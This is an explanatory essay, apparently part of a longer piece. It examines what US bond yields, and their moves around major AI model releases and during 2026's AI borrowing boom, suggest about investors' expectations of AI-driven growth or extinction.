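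The incentives are still lopsided. If unfounded fear of extinction pushed the 30-year rate up to 8%, investors who disagreed could lend at that rate and would be alive to collect, and their lending would bring the rate back down. If complacency kept the rate at 2%, investors who expected extinction could only spend more or hope that others would panic early enough for them to profit. Bond prices should therefore reflect optimists' views more than those of pessimists with equal wealth and equally good information, much as the price of "no" on Manifold depends on people who can win.

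### When faster growth lowers rates

The argument so far assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable to bond buyers. Nicholas Decker questions this in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Growth can bring better goods as well as more of the same ones. If AI will produce a drug in 2040 that adds 20 healthy years of life, a person who already has enough food and clothing might want to save every spare dollar for it. A dollar in 2040 would then be worth more to that person than a dollar today, and interest rates could fall even as people become much better off. Andrews and Farboodi report that the 2026 paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledges such exceptions in an appendix. Rates might also stay flat if people don't look ahead, or if they judge their spending against a standard that rises with everyone else's spending.

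Risk can also cancel most of the effect of growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that heavy spending by American technology companies implies expected long-term growth of about 7% a year. With *γ* at 1 and no uncertainty, such growth would add about five percentage points to the real rate. In the paper's model, the rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a point, because growth is so uncertain that investors badly want safe assets. These investors also dislike risk more than they want to spread their spending evenly over time, which the simple rule can't represent because it uses *γ* for both.

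Maresca's two models show how much depends on who benefits from AI. In the 2025 model, AI replaces every worker on the day it arrives, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the machines. Each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its relative wealth that day, and the parameter λ sets how strongly. If λ is 0, all households get the same share. A household that is 10% richer than the rest gets 10% more if λ is 1 and about 46% more if λ is 4.

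Households therefore compete to accumulate capital before AI arrives. A household that lends money to another gives up capital that would have helped it compete, so it demands extra interest. The table shows the resulting rates in the first year.

| Importance of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra's dates | 30-year rate, Cotra's dates | One-year rate, Metaculus dates | 30-year rate, Metaculus dates |
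|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Moving from no competition to proportional competition has by far the largest effect. The Metaculus dates raise the one-year rate more than Cotra's because they put more probability on transformative AI arriving in the next few years. Since all households start with the same wealth and save the same amount, none ends up richer than the others, and they would all be better off if they could agree to save less.

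The households in this model save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca concedes is extreme. The result also depends on the narrow assumption that capital counts towards a household's share and bonds do not. If the two counted equally, lenders would lose nothing in the race for wealth and would need no extra interest. The interest rate would then follow the return on capital, which falls in the model as households build more factories and machines than they can use profitably. The race could therefore lower rates instead of raising them.

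Maresca's 2026 paper reaches the opposite conclusion. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if people adopt AI very quickly.

In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, households differ, and AI shifts wealth towards those that own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and depend on wages that AI threatens. Their spending can fall while the economy booms, and they save because they fear becoming poor. This could also explain why yields have fallen around the release of major AI models.

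A simplified example, with *γ* at 1 and impatience at 1%, gives similar figures. Suppose workers normally expect their spending to grow by 2% a year, and so lend at 3%. Now suppose AI creates a one-in-five chance that their spending will fall by 10% next year. Because they might need the money badly, they become willing to lend at 0.3%. Shareholders account for half of the economy's spending and expect to spend 20% more next year whatever happens to the workers. Expected growth in total spending is then almost 10%, although the workers' rate is close to zero.

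The shareholders in this example would be willing to pay up to 21% to borrow, so their demand for loans would normally drive the rate back up. It can stay near zero only if something stops them from borrowing, such as lenders' limits or the risk of ruin if their shares crash while they are in debt. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had assumed the reverse in 2023, arguing that richer investors have more influence on prices, so even if only a small elite expected vast wealth, its wish to spend early would push rates up. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The two sides thus disagree about whether workers would share in the boom and how easily the people who gained from it could borrow from everyone else.

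## What bond yields have done as AI advanced

Good news about AI should raise long-term interest rates according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, but lower them according to Maresca's 2026 model. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around the 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. Yields fell around those dates, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after the release.

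A ten-basis-point fall in yields raises the price of a promise to pay $1 in 30 years by about 3%. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a typical release, possibly because news leaked. Outside testers had some of the models in advance. The evaluator METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But yields could also have fallen early because of something unrelated to AI, with a release happening to follow.

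### Could the fall be a coincidence?

Bond yields move every day for many reasons, and 30 release dates is a small sample. Sixteen of them were in 2025, so close together that a week of large moves could count towards several releases. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. They then ran a permutation test, which compares the results for the real release dates with results for random dates.

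In this test, a computer picks random trading days as fake release dates, matching the real number of releases in each year, and measures how yields moved around them. It repeats this 5,000 times. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the real one if releases had nothing to do with yields. For ten-year bonds, it was below 0.01 using three weeks on each side of a release, and 0.04 using six.

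The permutation test assumes that releases fall at random within a year, but labs watch one another, and one launch may lead another lab to release sooner. A second test keeps the real dates and shifts the whole record of yields up to 199 trading days forwards or backwards. This accounts for clusters of releases, but it needs so much data from after each release that it leaves out every release after 7 July 2025.

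OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, which happened to be four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into government bonds. Dropping that date, or any other single date, makes little difference to the results. Without certain sets of two or three dates, yields still fall, but not by a statistically significant amount.

### Good news and bad news

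Because a release can also disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi sorted releases into good and bad news using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. They compared the median forecast three weeks before each release with the median three weeks after. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

The p-values in the table are corrected for testing many bonds at once. Without this correction, a researcher who tests enough bonds will eventually find a "significant" result by luck.

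| Releases and test | Three weeks each side | Six weeks each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news, shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The falls in yields cluster around good news. The evidence for them is fairly strong when the period covers three weeks on each side of a release, but with six weeks on each side it depends on the test. Over the shorter period, yields also tended to fall most around the releases that brought the forecast date forward most. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.50 for ten-year ordinary bonds and 0.61 for inflation-linked ones. Over the longer period, it dropped to 0.15 and 0.22.

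If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases weren't bad. Metaculus also asked whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, and the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good releases and 0.5 points around the supposedly bad ones. Their explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023, because from autumn 2023 forecasters put the probability above 95%, which left it little room to rise.

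Christensen and Rudebusch object to the long periods because plenty of other economic news arrives in six or twelve weeks. They counted only three days around each release and corrected the date of one release, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from January 2025 to December 2024. The ten-year yield still fell by an average of 1.3 basis points per day over those 75 days. So the result doesn't depend on the long periods, but this isn't independent confirmation because they used almost the same releases.

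### Turning the fall into beliefs

To infer beliefs from the fall, Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the usual interest-rate formula. In it, each percentage point of extinction risk raises the real rate by one point, and each point of growth raises it by *γ* points. They looked at inflation-linked rates for lending that starts ten years ahead, when AI should already have affected growth. The average release lowered those rates by 0.098 percentage points compared with ordinary dates.

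If the whole fall came from lower expected growth, and *γ* is 2, investors must have cut their forecast of annual growth by half of 0.098, or 0.049 points. If it came from extreme outcomes, meaning extinction or abundance so complete that money has no use, they must have lowered the annual probability of one by the full 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, but it should lower them more for longer loans, and there is almost no such pattern in the data.

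Multiplying the figures by 30 releases gives 1.47 percentage points of annual growth or 2.93 percentage points of annual probability, which Andrews and Farboodi find surprisingly large. For the annual probability to fall that far, investors must have started with an estimate of at least 2.93%, or about a one-in-four chance per decade. Their estimate could have started lower only if other news kept raising it between releases.

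The direction is just as odd, and it is the reverse of what Chow and colleagues expected. On this reading, investors learned that powerful AI would come sooner and concluded that the economy would grow more slowly or that extinction and abundance had become less likely. An investor might conclude this, perhaps because each new model turned out to be useful and harmless.

The price-ratio check tests half of this reading. Suppose investors cut the chance that money will be worthless in 20 years from 10% to 9%. The price of every bond that matures then should rise by about 1.1%, so the relative price of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds should stay the same. Around the 30 releases, however, ordinary bonds gained on inflation-linked ones at maturities of nine years and more, most clearly at the longest maturities.

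A change in the chance of an extreme outcome therefore can't explain the whole fall. It could still explain part of it, because the check detects other influences but doesn't measure their size. The most natural candidate is inflation. Ordinary bonds lose value when prices rise, so their gain suggests that investors expected lower inflation in the long run.

### Safer debt

The formula treats government bonds as safe. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) drop that assumption and reach the much more optimistic conclusion that yields fell because investors expected more growth.

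They argue that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises with it but most spending doesn't. According to rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth does the opposite, which makes the government more likely to repay its debts without inflation or default.

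Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would make US debt worth $1.3 trillion more, even after allowing for the higher real rates that growth normally brings. Yields would fall by about 70 basis points. They used an earlier version of the release study, with 17 dates, in which the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over fifteen days. On their figures, investors would need to expect only about 0.013 percentage points of extra growth per release to explain that fall. The estimate is rough, since their post also gives 101 basis points for the same extra growth.

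If safer US debt were the main cause, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around good releases. Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of five-year default insurance and found no lasting change. Christensen and Rudebusch used models of bond prices to remove the extra return that investors demand for risk, leaving an estimate of the real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. Safer debt should reduce the extra return, but the estimated real rate also fell, by 23 to 35 basis points in total around all the releases.

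Investors would also have to trust Congress to keep the extra revenue. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036. But more than half of that reduction could disappear if people live longer and draw more benefits, displaced workers need support, and income shifts from wages to more lightly taxed capital.

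### Richer savers and lower inflation

Andrews and Farboodi summarise another explanation, proposed by the economist Ricardo Caballero. Wealthy households save more of each extra dollar than others do. If AI mainly enriches them, they will invest some of the extra money in bonds, and yields will fall. Like the argument about safer debt, this explanation is compatible with optimism about growth. In Maresca's 2026 model, by contrast, yields fall because people who depend on wages fear becoming poorer.

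Caballero's explanation suggests that share prices should rise when yields fall, because that is how most investors in AI would become richer. Yet neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually around the releases. This weakens the explanation but perhaps doesn't refute it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private throughout the period and their owners' gains wouldn't have shown up directly in the stock market.

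Investors may have expected lower inflation and lower official interest rates. US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has called AI "structurally disinflationary". If AI lets companies produce much more at lower cost, the Federal Reserve can keep rates low without overheating the economy. This would fit both the fall in yields and the change in the price ratio. But Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve official, expects AI to raise rates because companies will want to borrow and invest more. Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for the competing explanations in data on saving or in forecasters' surveys about inflation.

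None of these accounts explains on its own why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Each also requires something like the argument that the bad news wasn't really bad.

### Open and closed models

The study covered only releases of closed-weight models, which run on the developer's computers or those of its partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run or modify it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones, up to August 2025.

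Relative to their usual trend, 30-year yields fell 13 to 18 basis points between fifteen trading days before a closed release and fifteen trading days after it. By the same measure, they rose 11 to 15 basis points around an open release. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

If open releases offset the effect of closed ones on yields, investors' beliefs may not have changed much overall, and the 2.93 points largely disappear. The contrast also makes it harder to attribute the yield changes to AI progress itself, because open and closed models use similar technology.

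Björkegren suggests several possible reasons. Thousands of ordinary companies can adapt an open model and may need to borrow to do so, whereas large technology companies could pay for much of their investment in cash. Open models might spread the gains more widely, so that more people expect to be richer. They might also make a catastrophe seem more likely, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Any of these would raise yields, and the data don't separate the effect of expecting a catastrophe from the other effects.

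The studies directly disagree about the role of good news. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back. However, mixing open and closed models could hide a difference if good news has opposite effects for the two, and there were too few releases to tell. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 Meta and DeepSeek dates to their own list as a check, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The rise in yields around open releases is also less certain than the contrasting fall, because in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend.

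### The rise in yields in 2026

While researchers debated these small falls, long-term real yields rose. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish drew their conclusion about transformative AI. By August 2026 it was about 3%, close to its highest in 18 years, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). Ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were also around their highest in more than a decade. Expected inflation had barely changed, so most of the recent rise in ordinary yields came from higher real yields.

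Ordinary yields climbed further to a 24-year high in early October, then fell sharply. By 12 November the ten-year yield was back at 5.10%, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear than the AI fallout* (2026).

Borrowing by AI companies may be one cause of the rise in yields. When more borrowers compete for the same savings, all of them have to offer higher yields. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put the companies' investment at $750 billion to $850 billion a year and likened it to a federal stimulus package. The Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* discusses US Treasury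 Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the companies' bond sales caused a sell-off in August.

When companies sell bonds to build data centres, they take up savings today, which would raise yields even if AI turned out to be useless. AI can therefore raise interest rates even if bond buyers expect neither extinction nor 30% growth.

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks argues from data on national saving and investment that the budget deficit is the main cause of higher yields, and that the AI theory is popular in Washington because it distracts from the deficit. Borrowing figures support his view. At the pace of early 2026, AI companies would sell about $350 billion of bonds in a year, while the government has to borrow about $1.9 trillion. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that AI companies' bonds have begun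 to pay noticeably more than government bonds. As the two become less alike, they compete less directly for the same buyers.

But the deficit was already huge in 2025, so its size alone doesn't explain a sudden rise in yields. AI borrowing changed much faster than the deficit did. Investors may also have become less willing to tolerate a deficit they had accepted for years, even if it didn't grow.

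The other, more ordinary explanations are that the US economy was growing well, traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates, and central banks had stopped buying bonds. AI might have contributed to the stronger growth, but in 2026 much of that contribution came from building data centres.

Christensen and Rudebusch tried to measure how much of the earlier rise came from the deficit. Their estimates of the long-run real rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points between their lows in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025. They added up the changes around 52 pieces of budget news, such as election results and official cost estimates, which explained only about a fifth of the rise. The estimates fell on net around AI releases and around central bank meetings. They call the unexplained part of the rise a puzzle. However, their data end before 2026, and their method may miss unease about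 debt that builds gradually rather than on the day of an announcement.

### Two scares about AI

In mid-October, investors began to doubt that AI companies would earn enough to repay their debts. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. On 15 October, the ten-year government bond yield fell nine basis points to 5.10% and the 30-year yield fell ten to 5.43%, even though two new inflation reports would normally have raised them. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, concluded that investors now expected slower growth because the AI boom might fade.

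That explanation is plausible, but frightened investors also tend to move money from shares into government bonds, and MarketWatch describes such panic buying in October. Less borrowing by AI companies would also lower yields. The fall in yields fits all three explanations equally well.

In early November AI shares fell again, this time over fears of stricter rules and permits for data centres. Brooks treated the week as a natural experiment, reasoning that if AI investment had been holding yields up, they should drop once investors expected less of it. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the sell-off had essentially no effect on long-term yields, which Brooks takes as support for his view that the deficit is keeping them high.

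A single week is weak evidence, especially as yields had moved the other way three weeks earlier. A fall in share prices doesn't cancel the bonds companies have already sold or the data centres they have started. Other news can also hide AI's effect on yields. In the week to 12 November, traders raised the odds of two Federal Reserve rate increases by the end of January from 11% to nearly 70%, according to MarketWatch. Even half that change could easily have offset a fall in yields due to AI. The November episode still counts against the simplest version of the AI explanation, in which yields follow the fortunes of AI companies from week to week.

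Yields thus fell around the release of impressive models, and fell again in October when AI looked like a bad investment. The model releases were news about what AI can do, while the October scare was about whether the people paying for data centres would get their money back. Either kind of news can lower yields, so we can't tell from a bond price which kind investors received.

### Falling on the news, rising over the year

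AI releases affect yields on a small number of days, and other factors move them during the rest of the year. Christensen and Rudebusch report average daily changes for January 2020 to September 2025. Multiplying each average by the number of days gives the totals below.

| Ten-year US government bond | 75 days around AI releases | 1,356 other days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yield | down 1.0 point | up 3.3 points | up 2.3 points |
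| Inflation-linked yield | down 1.0 point | up 2.6 points | up 1.6 points |

The same can happen in 2026, when heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies adds to yields month after month. Both studies of releases end in 2025, so nobody can be sure that it has. AI may lower yields on the day of a release and also raise them as companies borrow to build the next model.

The release studies measure changes, so they can't show what probability investors initially assigned to an extreme outcome. A fall of 0.098 percentage points in the annual probability could take it from 3% to about 2.9%, or from 0.1% to almost zero. Bonds would respond in nearly the same way in both cases, even though the starting probabilities differ by a factor of 30.

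The level of yields looks more promising because it should reflect everything investors believe, but it also reflects everything else that affects yields. The 30-year real yield rose by 1.4 percentage points between the end of 2022 and August 2026. The table shows how much each possible cause would have to change to produce the whole rise by itself. For deficits, it uses two estimates that Christensen and Rudebusch cite. The economist Thomas Laubach found that adding 1% of GDP to the expected deficit raises long-term real rates by about 25 basis points, while a more recent survey of studies gives a range of one to six basis points.

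| Sole cause of the rise | Change needed |
|---|---|
| A new fear that money will be worthless within 30 years | A 34% chance, up from zero |
| Faster growth, with *γ* at 1 | 1.4 points a year |
| Faster growth, with *γ* at 2 | 0.7 points a year |
| Larger deficits, on Laubach's estimate | 5.6% of GDP |
| Larger deficits, at the top of the survey's range | 23% of GDP |

The 34% could be reported as evidence that the bond market fears extinction, but even that figure would include the chance of limitless abundance. An economist who trusted Laubach's estimate could attribute most of the rise in yields to deficits and almost none to AI. This disagreement about deficits is large enough to hide a substantial risk of extinction.

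It is even harder to tell from yields when investors think money may lose its value. In principle, an observer could compare bonds of different lengths, as with survival contracts, and look for a break at that date, such as 2035. Andrews and Farboodi found no such break. Around good news, ordinary yields fell by similar amounts at most maturities, and inflation-linked yields fell most on the shortest bonds. Even a break at 2035 would not identify its cause, since investors might only expect the government to borrow more from then on.
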